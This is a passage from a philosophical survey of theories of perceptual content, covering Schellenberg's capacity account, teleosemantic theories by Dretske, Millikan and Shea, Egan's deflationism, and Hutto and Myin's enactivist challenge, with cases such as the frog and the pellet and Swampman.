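Another problem is how the parts of a content belong together. Suppose someone hallucinates a white square cup and a red round cup, and a moment later a white round cup and a red square cup. She employs the same capacities both times, for cups, white, red, square and round, but the contents are different. If she saw the cups, the places where she singled out the colours and shapes could determine which colour went with which shape, but in a hallucination she singles out nothing at any place. Schellenberg proposes that the capacities are "co-directed": she first directs her capacities for white and for square together, and later her capacities for white and for round. This would make the two uses different, as a constitution claim requires. But the proposal relies on her being directed at cups that don't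 exist, which a theory of content ought to explain.

### Capacities and dispositions

Matthew McGrath asks what allows perceptual capacities to ground content, consciousness and evidence when many other dispositions do not. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water and not in oil, but that doesn't mean it represents water. He also insists that Schellenberg describe the capacities without presupposing content, and thinks this prevents her from relying on capacities to classify. If Raul classifies a patch as red, exercising that capacity already involves content about the patch.

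Schellenberg agrees that classification does not help, and that dispositions alone are not enough for her purposes. Her account of content relies on the argument from repeatability and accuracy. In explaining why perception provides evidence, she adds that capacities are not dispositions. A disposition manifests when something triggers it, whereas a capacity is a mental tool that a person uses "more or less deliberately". She says that causal facts alone do not account for its use.

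This reply has some force, because a capacity with a function can misfire, whereas salt that fails to dissolve hasn't misfired. But the claim about deliberate use doesn't fit perception well. When Raul opens his eyes, he usually sees the red patch without choosing to. To employ his capacity for red on purpose, he would need an intention to do so, and intentions have content. It is also unclear what exercising a capacity involves beyond causes, especially since Schellenberg wants to ground the mind in the physical world.

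So the function must make the difference, and Cohen asked what gives a perceptual capacity its function. Schellenberg denies that the function depends on the owner's evolution or learning, though it does in many theories that derive content from functions. On her view, if lightning accidentally produced an exact duplicate of Raul, the duplicate would have all of Raul's capacities and perceive just as he does. She distinguishes three questions: what function a capacity has, how it came to have it, and how anyone can tell. She says her theory needs to answer only the first, just as a teacher can explain the plus sign without telling its history.

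Those three questions leave out the question of ground, which is what gives the capacity this function rather than another. The plus sign stands for addition because people use it that way, so its function derives from their use, as a calculator's does. Schellenberg doesn't claim the analogy is perfect, and she holds that the functions of capacities don't depend on anyone's interpretation. But then something else must explain why Anna's capacity is for red things, rather than for things that are either red or white under a red bulb. The possession condition doesn't decide between these unless "good lighting" already excludes the bulb, and a theorist needs some reason to call one kind of lighting good. Schellenberg criticizes Fodor's causal theory for failing to exclude such disjunctions. Her own theory excludes them only if the function does, so without an account of functions the disjunction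 problem remains.

### Byrne on seeing, and Hornett on the senses

Byrne also suggests a simpler theory, on which the relevant capacity is just the capacity to see. Schellenberg replies that nobody simply sees, because a person always sees by discriminating and singling out things. Byrne's counterexample, taken from David Lewis, is a prosthetic eye with a loose wire. When the wire happens to make contact, the wearer apparently sees by a fluke, without having a capacity to see. Schellenberg agrees that the wearer sees at those moments, and says she then also has states with content and gains evidence. This answer fits a theory that doesn't require capacities to be reliable.

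Byrne also raises a more direct objection to the constitution claim. Someone could accept that seeing a cup requires singling it out, but hold that the perceiver is in her perceptual state because of her inner state, which could be the same if there were no cup. Singling out the cup would then be necessary for seeing it without being what the perceptual state consists in. Schellenberg answers that the inner state arguably consists in discriminating and singling out particulars. A defender of Byrne's alternative would want an argument for that, since the inner state can occur in a hallucination, when the perceiver isn't singling out anything.

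Hornett (2021), in *Perceptual capacities, discrimination, and the senses*, argues that Schellenberg has chosen the wrong capacities. A woman who goes blind may still be able to tell cubes from spheres by touch. The natural explanation is that she has lost one capacity and kept another. But if capacities differ only in what they single out, people employ the same capacity for cubes whether by sight or by touch. On that view, the woman has lost a way of employing a perceptual capacity, but not the capacity itself.

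Hornett also considers a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in the seventeenth century. If someone born blind could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gained her sight, could she tell by looking which was which? Schellenberg's conditions seem to guarantee that she could, because she already has the capacities and now has working eyes as well. But the question is empirical, and Richard Held and colleagues reported in 2011 that newly sighted patients could match one seen shape to another but at first did little better than chance at matching a seen shape to one they had felt. Schellenberg could avoid the problem by distinguishing the capacity to single out cubes by sight from the capacity to do so by touch. She would have to give up her individuation condition, but the argument from capacities to content could stay much as it is.

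Hornett's other objection is that perceiving in general is not discriminating. People discriminate red things from things that aren't red, but he asks what the general capacity to perceive could discriminate things from. If the contrasting things are imperceptible, nobody can register the difference, and if they are perceptible, the general capacity covers them too. Schellenberg might reply that there is no general capacity, only many specific ones. Hornett thinks nothing would then make them all perceptual, though perhaps it would be enough that each works through one of the senses.

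He prefers to count the senses as the basic capacities, which people have to different degrees and in different respects. A short-sighted woman who sees every colour and a colour-blind woman with sharp vision both have sight, and each sees better than the other in one respect. If he is right, the capacity to discriminate scarlet is just sight. Seeing scarlet and seeing blue would then exercise the same capacity, and something else would have to explain why they differ in content.

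### Two matchboxes seen as one

Openshaw and Weksler develop a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which a person appears to perceive an object without using a capacity that picks it out. Elizabeth looks into a stereoscope, a device that shows each eye a different scene. There is a red matchbox in front of her left eye and an identical one in front of her right, but it looks to her as if there is just one. Openshaw and Weksler think that she sees both, since there is no reason to say she sees one and not the other. Elijah looks at a single matchbox in the ordinary way. The light reaching his eyes is just like that reaching hers, and the two are internally identical.

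On Schellenberg's account, Elizabeth and Elijah must be employing the same capacities. The trouble is to say how this enables Elizabeth to see two matchboxes:

- She might employ one capacity once and thereby single out both. The capacity would then have to be neutral about number, and so would the experience of someone hallucinating a matchbox. But to him it seems that there is exactly one.
- She might employ the capacity twice, once with each eye. Elijah would have to do the same, and with both eyes open people don't have two separate experiences. A pencil that points away from the viewer appears at a slightly different angle to each eye, and with both eyes open she sees a compromise between the two.
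- She might see neither matchbox. Yet she can know by looking that there is a red matchbox in front of her, and Schellenberg herself holds that such knowledge requires successful perception.

Openshaw and Weksler conclude that the environment helps determine which capacity a person employs. Elizabeth employs a capacity to refer perceptually to two matchboxes, without knowing it, and Elijah employs a capacity to refer to one. They compare this to a golfer who swings at thin air in her office and so isn't exercising her capacity to strike a ball. Their proposal keeps the idea that perceiving is a successful use of capacities, but it gives up Schellenberg's explanation of hallucination, because a person who hallucinates a matchbox no longer has to be employing the capacity she would employ in seeing one. Treating these as capacities to refer also makes the circularity problem worse.

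### Naive realism

Naive realists, among them John Campbell and Bill Brewer, deny that perceptual states have content. They think perceiving is a relation of awareness between a person and things in their surroundings. For Campbell, what it is like to look around a room is "constituted by the actual layout of the room itself". He accepts that the brain processes information and that representations may have a role at the subpersonal level. Naive realists also accept that people form beliefs about what they see, and deny only that the person's seeing is itself a representation.

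Brewer argues that relations do not have accuracy conditions. Anna's sitting next to the fridge is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and a naive realist would say the same about her seeing it. This is a good objection to Schellenberg's third step, because she holds that a person either singles out a thing or fails to, and cannot single it out incorrectly. A naive realist can agree, and add that succeeding is being aware of the thing and failing is not being aware of it. On this view, error begins when the person judges that something is there.

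Schellenberg has two fairly strong replies. The first draws on the physicist Ernst Mach's observation that the same shape can look first like a square and then like a diamond, even from the same viewpoint. If perceiving were only a relation to the shape, this difference would be hard to explain. Naive realists could answer that there are different ways of being aware of the same shape, but those ways would then play much of the role that Schellenberg gives to content. The second reply is that when Kim hallucinates a white cup, there is no cup to be aware of. Many naive realists say that hallucinating is a different kind of state from seeing, though Kim can't tell the two apart. That view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the state seems to be about a white cup.

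Schellenberg thinks that neither the relation nor the representation is more basic than the other. When Anna sees a carton, she is related to it and uses her capacities on it, and her state thereby represents it. If the naive realists are right, there is no perceptual content for capacities to ground, and a theory of content must begin with beliefs.

### Burge on constancies

Tyler Burge disagrees with the naive realists, but he also doubts that philosophers have to explain perceptual content in terms of something simpler. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he treats perceptual representation as a basic psychological kind. Vision scientists explain seeing in terms of states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and he thinks this is reason enough to accept such states. The circularity argument has little force against him because he isn't trying to explain what representing is, so he can agree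 that a capacity to represent doesn't explain it.

For Burge, the mark of perceptual representation is *constancies*, which are capacities to represent a feature of the environment as the same while sensory stimulation changes. If Anna is one metre from a milk carton and steps back to two metres, its image on her retina shrinks to about half its height, but the carton doesn't seem to her to shrink. It also still looks white when she switches on a yellowish lamp. By contrast, a microorganism that swims towards light may only be responding to the stimulation it receives. Burge would say that it registers the light without perceiving anything.

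Schellenberg may need constancies, because her possession condition requires a person to be in a position to single out *any* thing of the relevant type. A tilted coin casts an oval image, so someone who responded only to round images would lack the capacity for round things. A capacity that satisfies the condition must work across such changes, which is a reason for saying that it concerns the coin and not the image on the retina. However, a camera with automatic white balance also compensates for a yellowish lamp, and nobody thinks that it sees what it photographs. If the camera is not a perceiver, constancy in this thin sense isn't sufficient for perception. Burge can exclude the camera by insisting that a real constancy is a capacity to *represent* something as the same, but this doesn't help someone who wants to explain representation by constancies.

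Burge and Schellenberg also disagree about attribution. Burge thinks that perception attributes properties to things, so when a white wall looks red to Anna under a hidden red bulb, her perceptual state falsely attributes red to it. Schellenberg considers discrimination more fundamental than attribution. On her account, Anna singles out the wall but employs her capacity for red baselessly, which leaves a gap where an instance of red would be. Schellenberg still has to explain why the gap belongs to the wall and not to the fridge in front of it. Burge can describe the mistake more simply, but he does so by taking attribution for granted.

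In a 2014 passage that Openshaw and Weksler quote, Burge says that early sensory states are caused by features of the environment and have the function of correlating with them, but have no accuracy conditions. Such a state can fail to perform its function without misrepresenting anything. If he is right, having a function that can go unfulfilled isn't enough for content, whether the function belongs to one of Schellenberg's capacities or to a part of the brain.

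## Functions and successful behaviour as the ground of content

Schellenberg says that perceptual capacities have functions, but doesn't explain what gives them those functions. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that derive content from functions, a thing's function comes from its history. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive, which is why their function is to pump blood. This explanation of function doesn't mention content. Since not every function yields content, a teleosemantic theory must also explain which functions do and what content they yield.

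### States that learning puts to work

Dretske's answer relies on learning. Some states of an animal's brain are *indicators*, which carry information about its surroundings as tree rings carry information about the tree's age. Suppose an animal finds peanuts sometimes on its left and sometimes on its right.

1. Before learning, a certain brain state tends to occur when there is a peanut on the left, but it has no effect on the animal's arm.
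2. The animal sometimes happens to reach left when the state occurs, and gets a peanut. The reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement.
3. Eventually the state makes the animal reach left. It has this effect because it indicated peanuts on the left, since otherwise the rewards would not have come.
4. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating a peanut on the left, and this is what it represents.

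If a shadow later triggers the state, the animal reaches for a peanut that isn't there, and the state misrepresents the situation. Dretske distinguishes two causes of the movement. The *triggering cause* is the brain state that produces it now. The *structuring cause* is the earlier correlation with peanuts, which explains why the state is connected to that movement rather than another.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) presents a dilemma about how close the correlation must be. If the state must never have occurred without a peanut during learning, it can be wrong only once the animal leaves the conditions in which it learned. But animals make mistakes while they are learning, and human experts keep improving for decades. If a looser correlation is enough, the state will correlate loosely with many things. A state that controls a bird's pecking may have indicated, to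 different degrees, a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark moving speck. Each of these made a reward more likely, so learning doesn't single out one of them.

### What the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan starts from the *consumer* of a state, the system that uses it. When a honeybee has found nectar, she dances in the hive. The angle of her dance to the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the number of waggles varies with the distance. The consumers are the other bees, which fly to the location that matches the dance. Following dances helped earlier bees survive and reproduce when the flight led to nectar. For Millikan, the dance therefore represents that there is nectar at that location and also directs the bees to go there.

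A dance that sends bees to a bare field is a mistake on this account. Mistakes could even be common, as long as the successes explain why bees still follow dances. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the account also covers new signals. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, such a dance would have a definite content, because bees evolved to follow the general rule that connects angles with directions.

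### Task functions

Many states in a brain act on one another before the animal does anything, so it can be hard to say which part is the consumer of which state. Shea drops the requirement that there be one. He begins with what the whole system achieves, and defines a *task function* as an outcome that meets two conditions:

- It is *robust*. The system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different external conditions.
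- It is *stabilized*. Producing it in the past has systematically helped to bring it about that the system produces it now, through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the individual organism alive.

A squirrel raiding a bird feeder meets the first condition, since it keeps its balance in the wind and starts again if it falls. A ball that settles at the bottom of a crater as it shakes does not meet it, because the ball does the same thing whatever its input. A designer's intention can replace the second condition, but Shea sets such cases aside because they depend on the designer's thoughts.

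A task function isn't enough for content. An embryo develops as male or female quite robustly because natural selection has favoured backup mechanisms, but this need not involve any representation. Shea also requires the system to perform its task by exploiting a relation between its internal states and the world. The relation can be a correlation, or a correspondence of structure like that between a map and a region.

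Shea's simplest example is a machine that moves along a line to a charging point, say at 80 centimetres. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the machine's position. Another, *t*, changed at random until the machine happened to reach the charger, and the recharge then fixed it at 80. The machine subtracts *r* from *t* and drives its wheels accordingly. At 30 centimetres the result is 50, so it rolls forward. At 95 the result is −15, so it rolls back, and at 80 it stops. If a fault makes *r* read 20 too high, the machine stops at 60 instead of at the charger. Shea would say that *r* misrepresents the machine's position, and that this explains the failure.

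If there is a lamp at one end of the bench, *r* also correlates with the brightness of the light. But brightness helps to explain how the machine reaches the charger only because it correlates with position. Shea counts a correlation as fixing content only if its role in explaining how the task is performed is "unmediated", meaning that the explanation doesn't need a further correlation like the one between brightness and position. So *r* represents position. Dretske requires the correlation to exist before learning begins, but Shea allows it to develop during learning, as it does when engineers train an artificial neural network.

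### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers usually compare these theories by applying them to a frog catching flies. In the simplified version, certain cells in the frog's retina each make the tongue dart to a particular place. A passing fly usually sets off one of these cells, but so does a dark pellet on a fine wire. The theories differ on whether a frog that snaps at the pellet has made a mistake.

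| Theory | What the cell's firing represents at that place | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, perfect correlation | Probably a small dark moving thing | No |
| Dretske, looser correlation | Not settled between dark thing, fly and food | Not settled |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Shea | A fly or flying food | Yes |

The first two rows stretch Dretske's theory, because the frog's reflex is inborn rather than learned. He allows that natural selection can give a state the function of indicating something, but denies that what the state indicates then explains the behaviour. If the frog's ancestors sometimes snapped at inedible specks, the firing could have correlated perfectly only with specks in general, not with food. On Millikan's theory, the systems that catch and digest prey are the ones that use the firing, and they did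 their job only when food arrived.

Fodor objected that natural selection doesn't determine whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things. If every small dark moving thing in the frogs' past was a fly, frogs that caught one always caught the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Being small and dark doesn't nourish a frog, so catching small dark things as such doesn't explain why the reflex persisted. This is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't settle whether the frog represents flies or food, because both are part of the causal explanation.

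Karen Neander defends the view that the frog represents a dark speck. She ties content to what an animal can discriminate, and argues that nothing inside the frog has malfunctioned when it snaps at a pellet. Egan (2020) explains in *Content is pragmatic* that certain cells in a toad's brain respond to moving wormlike shapes whether or not they are edible, so Neander's content describes the cells' responses better than "toad food" does. Shea answers that scientists who study these cells want to know how the toad tracks its prey, so the toad may still represent prey. He adds that Neander's content explains failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of inedible specks will go hungry, yet on her view its cells represent the specks correctly every time. Neander could reply that the toad goes hungry because the specks it correctly detects aren't food, but that explanation of its failure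 doesn't involve any misrepresentation.

### Abilities and histories

The frog's abilities to respond to small dark moving things and to catch flies from different positions are both capacities. They pass the test for non-representational capacities, because the frog succeeds at the first by darting when such a thing goes past, and at the second by getting a fly in its mouth. Natural selection, past learning and past survival are histories. The correlation between the cell's firing and flies is a relation rather than a capacity or a history, because it depends partly on the frog's eyes and partly on what lives around the pond.

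Shea's theory needs all of these, and a difference in history alone can make a difference to content. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that are drawn to red light. They follow the red of the setting sun up the hills, away from predators called snorfs that hunt in the valleys. Kimus cannot detect snorfs, and Pietroski thinks they represent only the red. Shea accepts that if kimus are as simple as the frog, their inner state represents the direction free of snorfs. A second population could respond to red in just the same way, but have ancestors that survived because the hills were warmer at night. On Shea's theory, the two populations seem to have the same capacities but different contents.

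If that is right, capacities alone do not constitute content. Content may still rest entirely on non-representational facts, but some of those facts are about the past. A function can even outlast the corresponding capacity, since a heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

### Swampman

In a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, can do whatever the original could do, but he has no history. If content depends on functions, and functions come only from evolution, then nothing in him has a function and none of his states has content, however long he lives. Many people find this hard to believe. Schellenberg holds that such a duplicate can have states with content.

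Shea accepts part of the unwelcome conclusion. His Swampman has no contents at first but soon acquires them, as he learns from feedback and his actions help to keep him alive. To defend the delay, Shea imagines two monkeys created by lightning, one that reaches for grapes and gets them and another that reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of every grape. Shea thinks there is at first no substantial sense in which the first monkey gets it right and the second gets it wrong. There is a success for correct representation to explain only after a while, when the first monkey's way of reaching has fed it and helped to preserve that way of reaching, while the second monkey's has done neither.

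The first monkey's first grape seems to be a success, because a hungry animal has found food. One could account for this by counting an outcome as a function if it *would* help the animal survive. Shea objects that almost anything would help in some circumstances, so far too many outcomes would count as functions. He also objects that future benefits cannot explain an animal's present behaviour. The first objection is more serious, because a theory of what content consists in need not explain how the behaviour arose.

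Shea's defence covers only states of an animal's parts, such as those that guide a hand. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experiences, which make the Swampman case so troubling. It is easy to accept that a newly formed circuit for reaching has no content yet, but much harder to accept that a man who seems to be wondering where he is has no thoughts. Shea's theory, as it stands, also doesn't explain Anna's belief that there is milk in the fridge. David Papineau applies teleosemantics first to beliefs and desires, but he relies on evolution and learning, so he too has to deny that Swampman has beliefs at the start.

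Buckner proposes that a representation's content depends on how later learning tends to change it rather than on its history. An agent that learns by prediction compares what it expects with what happens, and changes its representations when the two differ. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever such learning tends to make it track better over time. A child who bites into a wax apple gets an unexpected taste and becomes better at telling apples from wax. Her concept was therefore already of apples, although wax fruit could trigger it, and she made a mistake when she applied it to the wax.

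This makes the ability to detect one's own errors part of the ground of content, which is closer to the thesis about capacities than Dretske's or Millikan's view is. A duplicate made by lightning would have the same ability, so it would apparently have contents immediately. However, an expectation that turns out wrong already seems to have content. Buckner suggests that simpler kinds of content, which come from evolution and basic learning, might supply the first expectations, but then the account depends on history again. What the child's concept would come to track also depends on what she happens to encounter. If nobody ever shows her wax fruit again, she may never learn to distinguish it from real fruit.

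### Fly or food

Egan argues that Shea's theory determines content only by relying on theorists' preferences. A cell in the frog fires in response to flies, small dark moving things and flying food. All three connections are objective, and in her view none is more direct than the others. The connection with food gives a shorter explanation once someone has described the frog's task as getting food. But a preference for short explanations is a fact about theorists, and a naturalistic theory cannot use it to determine what the cell represents.

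In his book, Shea assumes that causal explanations pick out objective relations of dependence. He says that if these explanations depended on our interests, so would every science. Egan can grant this, because her complaint is that there are too many such relations. But Shea also gives a rough test for finding the right one. It is the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger. If the cell's firing were a better sign of food, the frog would eat better. It would gain less from a better sign of specks if no more of the specks were edible. That looks like a difference in the frog's situation, not in anyone's preferences, so Egan seems to be wrong about the specks.

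The test does not settle whether the cell represents food or flies, and Shea admits that nothing else does in such a simple animal. If a zookeeper flicked a scrap of meat past the frog, there would be no fact about whether the cell had fired correctly. Egan holds that a representation must have one definite content, but a state can be clearly wrong without one. If the cell fires at a pellet, it is wrong on either reading, because a pellet is neither a fly nor food.

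The content of inner states is more determinate in more complicated systems. Many animals can choose the larger of two collections, and they seem to use the same inner states whatever the collections contain. These states correlate with the number of objects and, to some extent, with their total surface area. Shea argues that only the correlation with number explains why the choices bring rewards across so many kinds of object. If a simpler animal used a similar mechanism only to join the larger shoal, its states might represent the number of fish rather than number in general.

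### Whether content does any work

In Egan's own view, content is not part of the explanations that cognitive science gives. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a theory of a cognitive ability describes a mechanism that computes a mathematical function and the environment in which computing that function is useful. For example, one mechanism in early vision computes the rate at which light intensity changes between neighbouring points. In a much simplified version, intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50 and 50 would yield differences of 0, 0, 40 and 0. In normal surroundings, a large difference usually marks the edge of an object. These facts explain how the mechanism helps an animal find edges, without reference to anything that represents an edge.

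Scientists still say that the state represents edges, and Egan calls such talk a *gloss*. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain, which they describe from the start in terms of seeing or knowing. It also lets them call a response to the border of a shadow a mistake. On her view, the state has accuracy conditions only relative to the gloss, and the choice of gloss depends on what the theorist wants to explain. She would say that the frog's state represents a fly if the study is about the frog's place in its environment, and a small dark moving thing if the study is about how the frog's eye works. Other philosophers go further and argue that biological functions yield no content at all.

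A reader of the précis objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, so a neutral theory cannot be separated from the gloss. Egan answered that these terms describe the ability the theory explains, but the explanation itself need not use them. That seems fair, since a physiologist can explain in purely chemical terms why a meal was satisfying.

Shea considers the objection that his theory makes content unnecessary. According to this objection, a robust outcome, a past recharge and an inner quantity that correlates with position already explain why the machine on the line reaches its charger, without any mention of representation. Shea replies, in a passage Egan quotes, that anyone who accepts these facts and their role in explaining behaviour has conceded all he needs and is disputing only the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is verbal,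 arguing that the inner states and their correlations explain success and failure whether or not they have content.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If having a certain content just consists in meeting Shea's conditions, then an explanation that cites those conditions already cites the content. Similarly, explaining a flood in terms of H₂O molecules doesn't show that water played no part in it. Egan's case therefore depends on her earlier claim that the facts don't determine a single content, and it is strongest where they are compatible with several.

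### A test case from face recognition

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that some neuroscience meets them. Egan says that scientists distinguish kinds of states by which mathematical function each state computes. If she is right, scientists should not treat two states that compute the same function as different kinds just because their contents differ. Heemskerk's counterexample is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of face-responsive cells in monkeys' brains.

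Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers. Half described its shape, such as the height of the eyes and the width of the face, and the other half described its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. They found that each cell in effect computes a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, like a unit in an artificial neural network. If a face were described by only two numbers, a shape value of 2 and an appearance value of 3, a cell with weights of 1 and 0 would give 2, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 would give 3. Both compute a weighted sum, but Chang and Tsao treat them as different kinds of cell because one responds to shape and the other to appearance.

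Egan could answer that different weights make a different function. Heemskerk replies that the weights are just numbers until someone says which features of a face they apply to, and that without this information the theory doesn't explain how monkeys recognize faces. This is true, but Egan already includes correlations with outside features among the facts about the environment. She needs to say only that one cell's firing correlates with shape and the other's with appearance.

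Heemskerk argues that content does more than this by considering what other parts of the brain can extract from the cells' firing. Researchers with good equipment can often decode more than the brain can use. If content includes only what the brain can decode, then a change in content must change either how well the monkey recognizes faces or how its brain does it. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, and they suggest that the brain decodes the cells in a similar way, but Heemskerk acknowledges that this needs further testing. The restriction also bears on the dispute over prey, because a toad's brain may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots. Its cells would then have the content that Neander attributes to them, even though the toad needs flies.

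## Minds without content and the role of social norms

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept the functions that teleosemantics relies on but deny that content follows from them. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they argue that frogs have no contentful states and that much human perceiving and acting has no content either. They think people have contentful thoughts only because they have learned to make claims in a public language. If this is right, skills and functions alone ground something simpler than representation, and Anna could not have believed that there was milk in the fridge before she learned to talk.

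*Enactivism* is the view that cognition consists largely in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, rather than in representing them internally. Its supporters often cite Rodney Brooks's robots. Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, mentions Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices but had no inner representation of the world.

### The hard problem of content

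Hutto and Myin argue roughly as follows.

1. A state has content only if it takes things to be a way that they might not be.
2. If a state merely covaries with something, so that the two tend to change together, it doesn't take anything to be the case.
3. The same is true of a state whose structure merely matches the structure of something else.
4. A biological function adds a standard that a state can fail to meet, but that standard concerns the organism's needs and not truth.
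5. So covariation, structural match and biological function do not add up to content.

This is the *hard problem of content*. Most defenders of teleosemantics accept the second and third steps, so the dispute is about the fourth. Hutto and Myin give two reasons for the fourth step. The first is that functions and covariation fully explain how an animal deals with its surroundings, which leaves nothing for content to explain. As with Egan's similar argument, one can reply that meeting these conditions may be all there is to having content.

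Their second reason is that being true is a different kind of success from being useful. A jumpy rabbit, for example, bolts at every rustle in the grass, though most rustles are only the wind. Bolting takes little energy and failing to escape a fox can be fatal, so natural selection favours the habit. The state that makes the rabbit bolt performs its function even when there is no fox, whereas a belief that there was a fox would be false. A defender of teleosemantics can answer that the habit survived only because there sometimes was a fox, and that the state is accurate only when there is one. This seems a fair answer, but it means that accuracy requires more than the state performing its function.

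Mohan Matthen objects that Hutto and Myin look for content in the wrong place. In an example adapted from his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Sally believes that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut. Even if both beliefs covaried perfectly with the facts, that alone would not lead her to conclude that the shop is shut. She draws the conclusion because human beliefs interact in ways that suit what they are about. Matthen therefore takes content to be a property that states have as parts of a system. The states may carry information only by covarying with things, but the system treats them in accordance with the logic of that information.

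He thinks perception works the same way. Some cells respond to circles, lines or ovals, and a brain area that recognizes faces becomes active only when these shapes are arranged in the right way. If the front of a car activates this area, later stages of the system will treat the car as a face, which looks like a misrepresentation.

This kind of organization isn't enough by itself to give a system content, since a pocket calculator has it and still depends on its users for content. But Matthen also thinks the relevant information depends on biological function, which the calculator lacks. Hutto and Myin can still say that function never amounts to truth, but to argue persuasively against Matthen, they would need to show that this is true even in a system whose states combine as their contents would require.

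### Aiming at a fly

Hutto and Myin still hold that a frog's snap is directed at the fly. They call this contentless directedness *ur-intentionality* and explain it by natural selection, as teleosemantics explains content. On their view, the frog's response has the function of targeting certain things, but the frog doesn't represent its target as a fly, as food or as a dark speck. They therefore see no need to choose between these descriptions, all of which can be true of the target.

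Matthen compares this to wrestling. A man can wrestle with the tallest man in Regina without knowing that his opponent is the tallest. But nobody would say that wrestling is *about* the opponent, so Matthen asks what makes the frog's snap more than an interaction. Hutto and Myin can answer that the snap has the function of targeting flies. This works well enough when there is a fly, but when the frog snaps at a pellet, the fly its response is supposed to target isn't there. On their view, the frog has failed, but none of its states is false.

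A reader of Hutto and Myin's summary objected that directedness is as open to rival interpretations as content is. The objection matters less for their view than for a theory of content, because on their view no state's truth depends on whether a frog targets flies or food.

Evan Thompson (2018), reviewing Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, objects that they concede the word "content" to their opponents. Thompson helped to found enactivism, and he agrees that basic cognition involves no inner representations. But he thinks things always appear to an animal in a certain way, which depends on the animal's skills and needs, and phenomenologists count this as part of the content of its experience. Hutto and Myin allow that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal, and deny only that this gives its experience conditions of truth or accuracy. The disagreement is therefore partly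 about how to use the word "content". But Thompson also holds that perception and skilled action are subject to norms of their own that are neither biological nor representational, and Hutto and Myin recognize no such norms in basic minds.

### Songbirds and ants

In 2015 Kenneth Aizawa asked what the brain does if it doesn't process information, and Hutto and Myin take up his question. It is especially hard to answer for memory. In a discussion of their book, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson challenged them to explain how birds learn to sing. A young bird listens to an adult's song and may then not sing for months. Its first attempts are terrible, but it hears itself, and its song slowly comes to match the adult's. If scientists deafen the bird, it never produces the correct song.

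Thomson concludes that the bird's brain has stored a representation of the song and compares each attempt with it. The bird starts badly and needs to hear itself, which would be hard to explain if listening to the adult had simply given it a set of movements to carry out later. Researchers have also found neurons that respond when a bird that isn't singing hears the adult's song. Blocking changes in the connections between neurons during the critical period disrupts the learning.

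Myin replied that hearing the adult sing changes the structure of the young bird's brain, which affects how the bird learns later. In his view, these changes are specific to one song but do not represent it, and calling them stored information adds nothing to an account of the neural connections themselves.

He is right that nobody needs to find a little recording in the bird's head. But a change in connections can carry content as easily as a pattern of activity can, so describing the change doesn't show that it has no content. The changed connections seem to set the song that the bird's attempts gradually approach. If they preserved a note wrongly, the bird would presumably learn the wrong note, however well it listened to itself. Shea's theory would very probably count this as misrepresentation. Hutto and Myin would say that the learning had failed in its function but that nothing in the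 bird was false, which brings the argument back to their fourth step.

Desert ants provide an even clearer case of error. After searching for food, they run more or less straight back to the nest. In a 2006 study, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf caught ants at a feeder and lengthened or shortened their legs. Ants on stilts ran past the nest before searching for it, and ants with shortened legs stopped too early. Once the ants had also made the outward journey on their altered legs, they judged the distance about right.

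The natural explanation is that some state in the ant tracks its steps and controls how far it runs. On stilts, the same number of steps takes the ant further. The nest can't be guiding it to the wrong place, since the nest isn't there. The state normally corresponds to the distance home, the ant relies on it, and the ant goes wrong because that correspondence has failed. That is most of what scientists mean when they say that an animal misrepresents a distance, even though one could avoid the word "representation" and describe the stilts as disrupting a correlation.

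Matthen adds that robots like Brooks's are poor models of animals because they store nothing. Even the sea hare, a marine animal with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a new stimulus. He allows that this may be only a change in one disposition. A dog that expects food at five o'clock is harder to describe that way. If the food doesn't come, it sits by its bowl, bothers its owner and slobbers. It is simpler to suppose that one learned state controls all these responses than that the dog learned each one separately.

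### From imitation to claims

Hutto and Myin think content arises in two stages. First, creatures without content respond to and copy one another, and attend to the same things. Then they develop public symbols and norms for using them. The practice of making claims matters most, because someone who makes a claim represents things as being a certain way regardless of what anyone says about them. Hutto and Myin quote Huw Price, who writes that speakers "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

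Social accounts of content face an obvious worry about circularity. Satne (2016), in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, sets it out in steps like these:

1. Contentful thought develops through taking part in social practices.
2. Taking part in those practices requires intelligence.
3. Intelligence requires intentionality.
4. Intentionality requires content.

In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) reject the conclusion that creatures would need content before they could join the practices that produce it. They argue that a creature can begin to take part if it can aim at things and respond to others without representing anything.

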